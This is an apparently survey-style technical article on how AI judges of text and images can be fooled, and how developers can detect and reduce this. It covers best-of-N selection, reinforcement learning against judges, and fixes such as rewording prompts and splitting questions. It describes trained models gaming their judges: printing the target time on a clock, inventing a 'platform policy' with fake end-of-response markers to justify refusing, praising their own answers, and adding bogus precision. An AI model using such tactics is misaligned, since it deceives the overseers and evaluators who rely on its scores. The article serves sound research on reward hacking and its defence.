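Larger judges weren't always safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate of false passes was low at 7 and 14 billion parameters but rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest rate and would have looked excellent in a test made up only of worthless outputs, but its agreement with human verdicts was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

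Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Taking the question out of the prompt worked much better on mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on a set of school arithmetic problems from 87.6% to zero. That won't help with creative work, because a judge can't tell whether a drawing fits a brief it hasn't seen.

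These judges accepted a colon even though they had the correct answer to compare it with. A judge of open-ended work has no such answer, so it might be easier to fool. But choosing between a blank canvas and a weak drawing is easier than judging the canvas alone. The rates in the table are therefore a good reason to run the test on a picture judge, but a poor estimate of how often it would be fooled.

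### Nonsense that sounds literary

Blank replies are easy for a person or a program to spot, but fluent nonsense is harder because it looks like real writing. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a March 2026 AFP report in The Star, describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether OpenAI's models would rate such nonsense highly. He began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality of each out of 10. One of the most extreme versions included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

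Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He found that they consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' rating of it. The work hadn't been peer reviewed, and The Star includes no response from OpenAI. It also gives no average ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, doubted that people are so different. He has a point, since readers do sometimes mistake obscurity for depth, but the flaw is still a problem for a developer who wants a judge to tell sense from nonsense.

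*What is Good?* (2026) suggests that fancy words aren't the main thing such models reward. Simplifying only the vocabulary of literary passages lowered a DeepSeek model's marks slightly, while removing all the literary features together lowered them by 5.6 points. The model may have recognised some of the passages, which could have kept its marks high. The two results can also both be true, since rare words may raise a bad passage's marks even if a good passage loses little without them. The experiments also used different companies' models.

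Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested text-only judges before relying on their opinions of stories. Each judge compared 60 stories with three kinds of deliberately bad alternative: the same words in random order, the first sentence alone, and a story written for a different prompt. The judges were seven versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with about 7 billion parameters. They included the raw models and versions from the later stages of training, when developers turn a raw model into an assistant.

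When asked which text was better, all seven judges chose the real story over the scrambled one 88% to 100% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two raw models still chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but the five trained ones did so only 13% to 48% of the time. Four of these mostly gave the same answer whichever order the texts came in. The fifth chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini think it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Because a judge that passes when asked "Which is better?" can fail on the same texts when asked "Which is more creative?", a developer has to run the test with the exact question the judge will get in use.

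The other two kinds of worthless output gave very different results. Every judge preferred the full story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time. But when the alternative was a good story written for a different prompt, the judges chose the story that matched the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which was better. They would be poor protection against a generator that submitted the same good story for every prompt.

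These are small models, and a large current one may do better. A judge that fails on scrambled text may still be useful on ordinary stories. But the developer can't rely on that judge alone to score a generator that might learn to produce scrambled text.

### How many trials are enough

Nik Khah and Bahreini set their pass rule before running the check, which guards against lowering the bar for a judge that narrowly fails. The rule required the judge to prefer the real story in at least 80% of the scrambled pairs. That was reasonable for testing whether a judge could do the task at all, but it is too lax for a judge used to select outputs or train on them, because the judge can pass while preferring the scrambled text in one pair out of five.

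A stricter rule needs more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose the true false-pass rate is $p$ and the judge makes $n$ independent judgements. The chance of seeing no false passes is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 trials this gives 5.8%. A judge that rejected all 50 blank canvases could still accept about one in 17. With 300 rejections in 300 trials, the limit falls to 1.0%. These limits are approximately $3/n$, which gives 6% and 1%. If the judge accepts one of the 50 canvases, the limit rises to about 9%.

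The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is an easy assumption to break. Sending the same white canvas with the same brief 300 times tests only that combination, and if the judge always outputs its most likely answer, the 300 runs amount to a single trial. Thirty canvases for each of ten briefs are better, but results for the same brief tend to be similar, so they count for fewer than 300 independent trials. Nik Khah and Bahreini had ten prompts, and treated the prompt as the unit when calculating margins of error for their main comparison. Three hundred different briefs with one blank canvas each would be best.

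The limit also applies separately to each kind of worthless output in the test set. If 300 trials are split among five kinds, each kind gets 60 and the limit is about 5%. Testing all five kinds on 300 briefs takes 1,500 judgements, or 3,000 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. That is affordable for most judges. A developer on a tight budget could start with 50 of each kind and stop if the judge fails badly, for example by accepting 20 of 50 blank canvases, because the exact rate would then hardly matter.

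A clean result applies only to the kinds of output tested, so running more trials won't reveal a weakness to a kind nobody thought to include, such as the null model's fake template. Some exploits appear only when a model is trained to score well with the judge.

### Retraining the judge on what it accepted

A developer who controls the judge's weights can train it on the outputs that fooled it. Zhao and colleagues did this with two Qwen2.5 models. They started from 160,000 answers that a larger model had marked as right or wrong. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a worked answer to each, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the solver needed to find two sets and their intersection. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and trained the models on the combined 180,000 examples.

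The new training data included none of the ten empty replies from their test. Even so, the retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% in the worst case. The retrained 32-billion-parameter judge accepted them 0.8% of the time on average, and 5.4% in the worst case.

Most of that improvement probably came from ordinary judge training, though. An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and was trained on the same 160,000 examples, but without the truncated answers. Its average false-pass rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the truncated answers lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. That is still worth having, particularly as ordinary accuracy barely fell. On 500 answers that people had checked, the retrained judge's agreement with the human checkers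 was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

The same method might work for a judge of drawings, with blank canvases, random shapes and printed briefs labelled as failures. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on text with reference answers, where an empty reply is always wrong, whereas a nearly empty drawing can be good. A judge trained on too many blank canvases might learn to mark down anything sparse, such as a fox drawn in three lines, so the training examples should include simple drawings that people like. The developer should also keep at least one kind of worthless output, such as random shapes, out of training. If the judge learns to reject the other kinds but still accepts that one, it has only memorised the examples.

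## What happens when the judge's score is optimised

A judge that rejects every worthless output in a developer's test set can still fail in use. The developer checks the judge's mistakes on a few hundred chosen outputs. A search or a training run goes through far more outputs and keeps the ones with the highest scores, including worthless ones that the judge scores highly by mistake.

### How a search finds rare mistakes

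Suppose that 1% of a generator's outputs fool the judge, meaning that they are bad but score higher than any good output. If a share $p$ of outputs fool the judge, a search over $n$ independent outputs will include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For 500 outputs, this probability is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. The search will typically draw about five such outputs and keep one because it has the top score. Someone who checked one random output would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

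| Outputs searched | Chance of at least one if 1% fool the judge | If 0.1% fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47% | 6% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A judge that is fooled a tenth as often therefore only holds out for a search ten times as long.

The share $p$ is lower than the false-pass rate because most of a generator's outputs are usually real attempts. If one output in 20 is worthless and the judge passes 1% of those, $p$ is 0.05%, and a search over 500 outputs has about a 22% chance of finding at least one that is worthless but passes. That judge could still have passed the tests, since 300 rejections in 300 trials can't rule out a false-pass rate of 1%.

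The calculation assumes that the exploit beats every good output. With whole-number marks, the exploit may only tie with the best ones. If five exploits and 20 good drawings all get 5 out of 5, and the search chooses among them at random, it will choose an exploit one time in five.

### When a longer search gives worse results

Judges usually give both good and bad work a range of scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-N in that case, using text problems with checkable answers. The kept answer is correct only if the best correct answer scores higher than the best-scoring wrong one.

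Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_c$ and spread $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean $\mu_w$ and spread $\sigma_w$. In a short search, the means matter most. In a long one, the spreads do, because the top score comes from the far end of a curve. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, searching helps at first and then hurts. The top wrong answer catches up with the top correct one at roughly

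$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose good drawings average 6 out of 10 with a spread of 1, and bad ones average 5 with a spread of 1.4. The judge would score a random good drawing above a random bad one 72% of the time, which looks respectable in a test, but $n^\star$ is only about 23. If bad drawings averaged 4, the judge would be right 88% of the time and $n^\star$ would be about 270,000. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore enormously increase how much searching is safe. Exploits would produce just this kind of wide spread among bad drawings, since most would get low marks and a few would get very high ones.

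Testing a judge by hand on pairs of good and bad work estimates the 72% or the 88%, which depends mostly on typical scores. It shows little about the few bad outputs that score highest, and these determine the result of a long search.

This pattern isn't limited to bell curves, and it can occur without any training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise and then a fall in performance as a common trend in best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines hacking by selection as a drop in the true reward, past some threshold, while the judge's score keeps rising.

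One response is to stop searching earlier. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores without knowing which answers are correct, treat the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers, and use the fit to estimate $n^\star$. This method seems risky for creative work, because a cluster of successful exploits could form the higher-scoring curve and be mistaken for good drawings.

Another response is to choose randomly among the outputs, with better odds for those that score higher. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. A moderate amount of randomness gave better results than always taking the top-scoring action, but the gain was modest and no single setting was best for every measure and type of error.

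Selection doesn't always lead to gaming. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) studied AI agents whose actions were chosen by a second model from several options, and whose finished work had to pass a verifier. An AI judge found reward hacking, such as edited tests or copied solutions, in only 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and this kind of selection, called best-of-N, didn't significantly raise the rate. This is good evidence that selection can be safe when a program checks the result. Selection by a picture judge is riskier because nothing checks its choice afterwards.

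### Eight turtles and the word "sixx"

Reinforcement learning against a VLM produced an exploit in image generation as early as 2023. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to follow prompts more closely. The VLM LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was how close the description was in meaning to the prompt.

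When the prompts asked for a particular number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling that number instead of drawing that many. One picture showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". Nobody had designed the reward to favour lettering, and the generator could hardly spell, but LLaVA read the text as the number. The clock with "4:45" printed on its face is a later example of the same problem.

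The same kind of reward worked much better on other prompts. Black and colleagues also trained the generator on animals riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator had never managed some of these, such as a dolphin riding a bike, but after training, the pictures matched the prompts much more faithfully. The improvements carried over to animals and activities that weren't in the training prompts. A developer who had tested only the bike-riding prompts would have had good reason to trust the reward, and would not have expected it to fail on the turtle prompts.

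The pictures also became more cartoon-like, although this was not part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that cartoons of animals doing human activities may be more common in the original training data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was adapting its pictures to the judge, though in a way that many people might not mind.

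### Judges that reason before marking

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports probably the clearest experiment on whether a better judge solves the problem, though it covers only text. The researchers used the large open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 stood in for the true quality that a developer wants. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, using about 164,000 answers it had scored. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three chat models, and the gold judge scored those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

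The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges gave a mark straight away, while reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. The main reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its marks.

With non-reasoning judges, the reward kept climbing, and most of the chat models reached the maximum of 9. The gold judge's scores rose for a while and then fell badly. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original chat model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried.

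With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's marks rose along with the reward. A developer who had only the scores would have had no reason to doubt that the reasoning judges had worked.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training was a weak predictor of which judges would do well. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

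| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's marks for the chat models after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on marks only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on marks only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
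| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge that agreed most with trusted ratings was one of the failures. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet one led to low marks and the other to high ones. Someone choosing a judge by agreement, which is the usual method, could easily have picked the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the 4B reasoning judge, refused, citing a "platform policy". It then printed a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and a note that the response had correctly refused the task. Below the note, it made up a policy banning essays, personal development plans and text of 350 words. In its reasoning, the gold judge accepted the policy as real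 and called the refusal correct, and it gave the response a 9.

The Llama model used this strategy consistently across the more than 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected. The strategy resembles the null model from the worthless-output tests, since both use a stock reply that imitates part of the judge's instructions. But here the reply emerged from training without anyone designing it, even though the judge's prompt already included an instruction to look for answers crafted to win a high score. Further changes to the gold judge's prompt to target this pattern didn't stop it either.

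### A high score in creative writing

The Llama model also did extremely well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark whose creative-writing part has 250 prompts. GPT-4.1 compares each of the model's answers with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for style.

| Model | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% |
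| Llama-3.1-8B trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the small model's higher score than Gemini 2.5 to adversarial answers. The model, trained with a pairwise judge, had learned to print end-of-text markers, praise its own answer repeatedly, and add requirements that the user had never set. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the brief. The model's own answer met them, while the other answer could lose marks for missing them. The 90.8% therefore measures how often these tactics swayed GPT-4.1's verdict, and gives almost no information about the quality of the prose. Without the style adjustment, the model won 99.2% of the time, ahead of every genuine system on the list.

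Arena-Hard did not provide independent confirmation because its judge shared a weakness with the one used in training. Using a different judge, different prompts and, for the pointwise-trained model, a different form of judgement would normally have been enough. Training on the gold judge's reasoning probably made a shared weakness more likely, since a small judge that imitates that reasoning will tend to accept the same bad arguments.

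The evidence is less clear on whether creative writing is easier to game than other work. The pointwise-trained model scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which are mostly about software and mathematics. This would fit the idea that a judge is harder to fool when there is something definite to check. But the pairwise-trained model scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, so a good enough exploit can work on both kinds of prompt. The same procedure also did less well with the two other chat models, so a developer could repeat it and not see the exploit.

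### Separating gaming from noise

A noisy reward wastes training but doesn't push the model towards anything in particular. To tell this noise from reward hacking, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* compares each trained model with its version from before reinforcement learning. The model sees a picture and a question, and must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A larger vision-language model then labels each reply as hacking or not.

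The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all the trained model's replies that the VLM labels as hacking. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, counted only among questions where the training reward prefers the new reply to the old one:

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr\left[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{new}}) > r(y_{\text{old}})\right]$$

Suppose 40 of 100 replies are hacks, an RHR of 40%, and the reward went up on 50 questions. If the reward were merely noisy, about 20 of those 50 replies would be hacks, so NRFR would also be 40%. If 30 of them are hacks, NRFR is 60%, and the reward is going up more often for hacks than for other replies. NRFR was above RHR in several set-ups, for both the smallest and the largest models tested.

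The study takes this as proof that training creates new failures. That is slightly too strong, because the old reply to the same question might also have been a hack, with a lower reward. Comparing old and new replies directly gives better evidence of new harm. Under the crudest reward, the VLM scored the smallest model's replies about one point out of 10 lower, on average, after training than before.

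Apart from small terms for length and repetition, that reward depended only on whether the model had answered or refused. A correct refusal earned 3 points and a correct answer earned 1.5, with the same amounts deducted for mistakes. A model that can't tell whether a question is risky does best by refusing whenever it thinks the chance of risk is above one in three. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so refusing everything scored higher than answering everything. Another version of the reward, which was answer-aware, gave credit for words shared with a reference reply.

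Size here means the size of the model in training, not of the judge:

| Size of the trained model | Hacking rate, answer-or-refuse reward | Hacking rate, answer-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models gamed the reward less, perhaps because they could tell harmless pictures from risky ones and had less need to play safe. Under the cruder reward, most of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and the further drop to 18.3% amounts to about three replies in a test of 320. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of replies were worse than before training. The answer-aware reward cut that to 26.4%. Improving the reward helped the 2-billion-parameter model more than doubling its size did, so a developer on a budget should probably fix the reward first.

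These results apply only loosely to creative work. The rewards were mostly fixed rules instead of AI judges, and the VLM that labelled the hacks is from the same family as the models that produced them. A larger model might also be better at finding subtle exploits in an AI judge, but a test with such obvious shortcuts wouldn't show that advantage.

### The same failure with an answer key

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found a case by accident while comparing rewards for another project. The comparison included 16 runs, one for each pairing of four text models with four mixtures of training tasks. In one run, Qwen3-4B was trained only on factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each reply to the reference answer. Around step 400, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, began to rise from about 5%, as judged by GPT-4o, and eventually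 reached about 95%.

The questions had known answers, so Su could check the replies with a simple program that looked for the reference answer in each one. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the replies, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer, compared with 8.0% before training. (The post's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" replies, but its table shows it as a share of all replies.) About 40 of the 47 or so replies that GPT-4o accepted didn't contain the answer, and the model had learned nothing useful about the questions. The post doesn't explain why the fixed sample gives 31.3% when the training curve reached about 95%.

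Su then asked GPT-4o to mark the same replies five times. The totals stayed between 32.0% and 34.0%, and at least 95% of the individual verdicts were identical in all five runs, so random error couldn't have produced the gap.

The trained model had learned to lay out its replies with headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o add this kind of structure to the untrained model's replies, without changing their answers, the accepted share rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Reformatting the trained model's replies raised the share by 10 points on SimpleQA but lowered it by 4 on the other set of questions. Layout was clearly part of the exploit, but the rewriting model may also have changed some content, so the test doesn't prove that layout was the whole exploit.

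Su later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and hasn't seen the problem since. That is encouraging, but the exploit had appeared in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, 20 runs in a row would be clean about 28% of the time even if the new prompt had no effect.

GPT-4o was fooled here even though its prompt contained the right answer, and a few lines of code were enough to show it. If Qwen3-4B had been writing poems, the same curve would have looked like a breakthrough, because no program can search a poem for a reference answer. A developer can recover a little of this protection by mixing in briefs with a checkable part, such as "exactly four wolves", and having a person or a counting program check that part throughout training. A generator that starts failing these checks while its score rises is gaming the judge. Passing them doesn't rule out gaming on qualities that can't be counted,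 such as beauty or style.

### Warning signs

**A sudden jump in score.** The score of Su's model began to rise sharply at around step 400. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gold judge's marks rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Compounding could produce this pattern. Suppose an exploit starts in one output in 10,000 and each step raises its odds by 2%. It would appear in about 0.5% of outputs at step 200, 4% at step 300, 22% at step 400 and 67% at step 500. The average score would barely move for 300 steps and then rise quickly. A developer who reads the 20 highest-scoring outputs every 50 steps has a fair chance of spotting the exploit well before it shows in the average. Real learning can also be sudden, so a jump doesn't prove there is an exploit, but it is a reason to read the outputs from before and after it. Outputs can also get worse without a jump,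 as the replies did while the answer-or-refuse reward rose steadily.

**Outputs can grow alike.** In Su's case, 59% of the trained model's replies on one set of questions had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. The invented policies and the cartoon animals are other examples. For text, the developer can count how many answers to different briefs share an opening, a layout or a stock phrase. For pictures, the developer can use an image model such as CLIP to measure how similar the outputs for different briefs are. Both results need to be compared with the original generator's on the same briefs, since some briefs naturally produce similar work. A trained generator may also have a house style that people like, so somebody has to look at what the outputs have in common.

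**Disagreement with a judge not used in training.** Black and colleagues trained a generator on four prompts with one preference model and checked it with a separate model that scores beauty. For "four wolves in the park", the beauty score began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures, or about 100 rounds of training, though the decline wasn't severe. Because the two models measure different things, the drop shows that the pictures became less attractive but doesn't by itself prove that the generator got the wolves wrong. The signal was clearer in Liu and colleagues' work, where the non-reasoning judges' marks rose while the gold judge's fell.

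Agreement between the two judges is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the invented policies fooled the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1. The second judge should come from a different model family, and the first should not have been trained on its marks or reasoning. The second judge also loses its value if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the generator it scores highest, because the developer is then optimising for its score too.

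When signs of over-optimisation appear, the developer needs an earlier version of the generator to go back to. Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent it, so they looked through the saved versions by hand and used the last one from before the pictures began to deteriorate.

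## Rewording the judge's prompt

The easiest fix for a known exploit is to change the question in the judge's prompt, which requires no training and hardly any code. This works best when the judge could already detect the problem but wasn't prompted to check for it.

### The procedure

1. Collect bad outputs that scored well. Take the 50 highest-scoring outputs from a search or training run and have a person pick out the bad ones. A random sample won't do, because exploits may be rare outside the top scores. Set half of the bad ones aside for step 4.
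2. Name what they share in one sentence. Give a colleague that sentence and a mixed pile of good and bad outputs. If the colleague can't sort the pile with it, the judge probably can't either.
3. Rewrite the question so that outputs with this feature fail.
4. Run the old and new questions on the bad outputs set aside, on the worthless outputs from the earlier tests, and on a set of good outputs that includes some unusual ones.
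5. Repeat the search, or a short stretch of training, with the new question and read the top-scoring outputs again. The next exploit may not resemble anything in the test sets.

The good outputs in step 4 are easy to forget, but without them a wording that rejects too much can look like the best one. Suppose the old question passes 30 of 40 bad outputs and 38 of 40 good ones. One new wording passes 2 bad and 37 good, and another passes no bad ones but only 12 good. The second wording does better on the bad outputs, but so would a judge that always answered no. Losing good outputs may not matter much in a search, which can generate more. It matters in training if the lost ones are all of one kind, such as sparse line drawings, because the generator will learn to avoid that kind.

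A new question also changes the scale, so the developer has to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones and reset any pass mark.

### Repairing the clock question

When Sabour and colleagues asked the VLM only whether the analog clock was showing 4:45, the search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face and its hands in the wrong place. Rewording the question to exclude this fault takes some care. Telling the VLM to answer no whenever there is writing on the clock would make it reject most clocks, since most have numerals. Banning only the digits "4:45" could lead the search to switch to "quarter to five". It would be better to add that the VLM must read the time from the hands alone and ignore any written time.

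Sabour and colleagues tried this kind of repair by making the question as long and unambiguous as they could and explicitly discouraging the known cheats. This worked when there were only a few edge cases, but it became brittle with four or more conditions. The score became hard to interpret, and the search got stuck at local maxima, which are pictures that no small change would improve, though much better ones exist.

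A likely reason is that a single yes-or-no answer gives little credit for partial progress. If a question has five conditions and a picture meets two of them, the correct answer is still no after it meets a third. The score may barely move, which gives little guidance to a search that works by small improvements. A low score also doesn't show the developer which condition failed.

The threshold of four is a rule of thumb. Sabour and colleagues give no figures for it, and it comes from one search method. Their judge for single pictures was a fairly small VLM with 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might handle more conditions. Extra conditions might also be less of a problem for best-of-N, since it chooses among finished pictures and doesn't need a path of small improvements.

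A judge seems able to handle one extra condition in its question. In their main benchmark test, Sabour and colleagues asked the VLM whether the prompt was a correct caption for the picture, and told it to answer no if the picture was blurry or pixelated.

### Splitting one question into several

The repair that Sabour and colleagues found more robust was to replace the clock question with three simpler ones. These asked whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9, and whether the second hand pointed at 12. The reward is the sum of the three scores:

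$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \text{sigmoid}(\text{logit}_k[\text{Yes}] - \text{logit}_k[\text{No}])$$

Each score lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 3. Some invented scores show how this changes the search:

| Picture | Hour hand | Minute hand | Second hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4:45" written on the face, all hands wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Hands at 7:45 exactly | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
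| Hands at 4:45 exactly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.85 |

A picture now gains credit for each hand that moves to the right place, and a low total comes with an explanation.

The three questions cover only the parts of a correct picture, so a written time should earn nothing, whether it is in digits, words or Roman numerals. A ban on known cheats, by contrast, would miss any cheat that nobody has seen yet. The drawback of the three questions is that a clock with correct hands and "4:45" printed across it would get full marks, so a developer who objects to the printing would need to add a fourth question.

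Adding the scores has a weakness too, because the search can prefer a wrong clock. The clock at 7:45 gets 1.95, while a clock at the right time but drawn so faintly that each answer scores 0.6 gets only 1.8. One way around this is to search with the sum and then accept the final picture only if all three answers are yes. Each question also adds a requirement, so a good clock without a second hand could fail the third one.

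Splitting the question triples the number of VLM calls, from 256 to 768 for best-of-256. The method that Sabour and colleagues used takes even more computation because it also needs gradients from the VLM while each picture is being made. Putting all three questions in one prompt would take less computation, but the answer to one could influence the answers to the others.

Separate calls don't make the answers fully independent either. If each question had a 10% chance of a wrong yes and the errors were unrelated, all three answers would be wrong in only one of every 1,000 pictures. The true rate could be much higher because the same VLM judges the same picture each time. If "4:45" appears on the face, for example, the VLM might also answer that the hands show 4:45 when they don't.

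Sabour and colleagues used the three questions to produce the correct clocks at the front of their paper, and they describe the method as more robust in practice. They don't report how often each version failed, so a developer should test both on a sample before paying for the extra calls.

### A rule against self-praise

Rewording has also stopped an exploit that appeared during training, though with a text-only judge. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs to answer questions about images. A program could check the answers to most of the questions, but some were open-ended, such as requests for a description or a caption. The language model Qwen3-32B scored the responses to these from 1 to 10 without seeing the images.

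In early runs, the trained model began adding remarks that were no use to the person asking. One response included a claim to have recorded every visible detail. Another included a statement that it fully satisfied the prompt and a justification for leaving out the usual box around the final answer. A third ended with a statement that it had met all the requirements. The responses also contained false precision, such as a 15-pixel gap between two fields on a login form, or exact colour codes that nobody could reliably read from a screenshot.

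Sarch and colleagues then gave the judge stricter guidelines, under which any response that commented on its own quality got a failing score of 1, however good the rest of it was.

A harsh rule like this makes sense because self-praise might still raise the reward after a small deduction. The training code converts a mark $s$ to $(s-1)/9$, so a mark of 1 becomes zero. For a purely open-ended question, that number makes up 80% of the reward and correct formatting the other 20%. A well-formatted response that would have earned an 8 gets a reward of about 0.82 without the boast and 0.2 with it. Some questions also include instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The judge's mark counts for less on these, so boasting lowers the reward by less. If the same response follows all of those instructions, it gets 0.91 without the boast and 0.6 with it.

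The rule probably has to be in the judge's prompt early in training. Sarch and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and, as in GRPO, rewarded each one relative to the group. If all eight boast, they all get a 1, and the judge's marks no longer favour any of them. A developer who notices the boasting only after it has spread may need to go back to an earlier version of the model.

Sarch and colleagues report that the strict guidelines were enough to overcome the gaming. They quote examples from the early runs but give no count of boastful responses before and after the change. One model's average performance on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 64.8 before training to 70.6 after it. This is consistent with a working judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines. Where those benchmarks needed an AI judge, Sarch and colleagues also used Qwen3 models, which may share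 weaknesses with the training judge.

The result is easier to believe for the self-praise than for the invented measurements, because a text-only judge can recognise a boast but can't check the size of a gap in an image it never sees. The same difference may explain why prompt changes failed against the invented content policies in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, where the judge had to realise that the policy was false to reject the response. The self-praise rule also named a specific behaviour. Hwang and colleagues found that naming the manipulation helped against printed briefs, while a general instruction to ignore superficial changes hardly helped.

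A judge of creative writing would need a narrower version of the rule, because a comic monologue might have a narrator who brags about his own genius, and a poem might be about itself. The rule should cover only remarks outside the work about how well it meets the brief, and the good outputs in step 4 should include one or two works with boastful narrators.

### Letting a model do the rewording

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) presents Demo2Reward, a method that automates the whole procedure. Its tasks are robotic, such as pushing a mug under a coffee machine, and have outcomes that can be checked. Creative work has no such outcome, so the results are better evidence about how automatic rewording behaves than about how well it would work on drawings.

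The judge is a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes five frames of video and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. Given a generic description of the task, it often output 1 too soon, for example when the robot had picked up an object but not yet put it in place. In one test, a robot controller trained on these outputs received high rewards without ever completing the task.

Demo2Reward starts with a few successful demonstrations, three for each simulated task and ten for a real robot. It cuts each demonstration into many clips, which all start at the beginning and stop at different moments. Each clip has a label for whether the task was complete when it stopped. A second VLM, called the meta-critic, then receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five examples that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction, and the judge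 tries this on all the clips. The new instruction replaces the old one only if it scores higher. This repeats 100 times, with the score

$$\text{score} = \text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1.01. The tiny weight on TPR reflects the view that a false pass does much more harm in training than a missed success.

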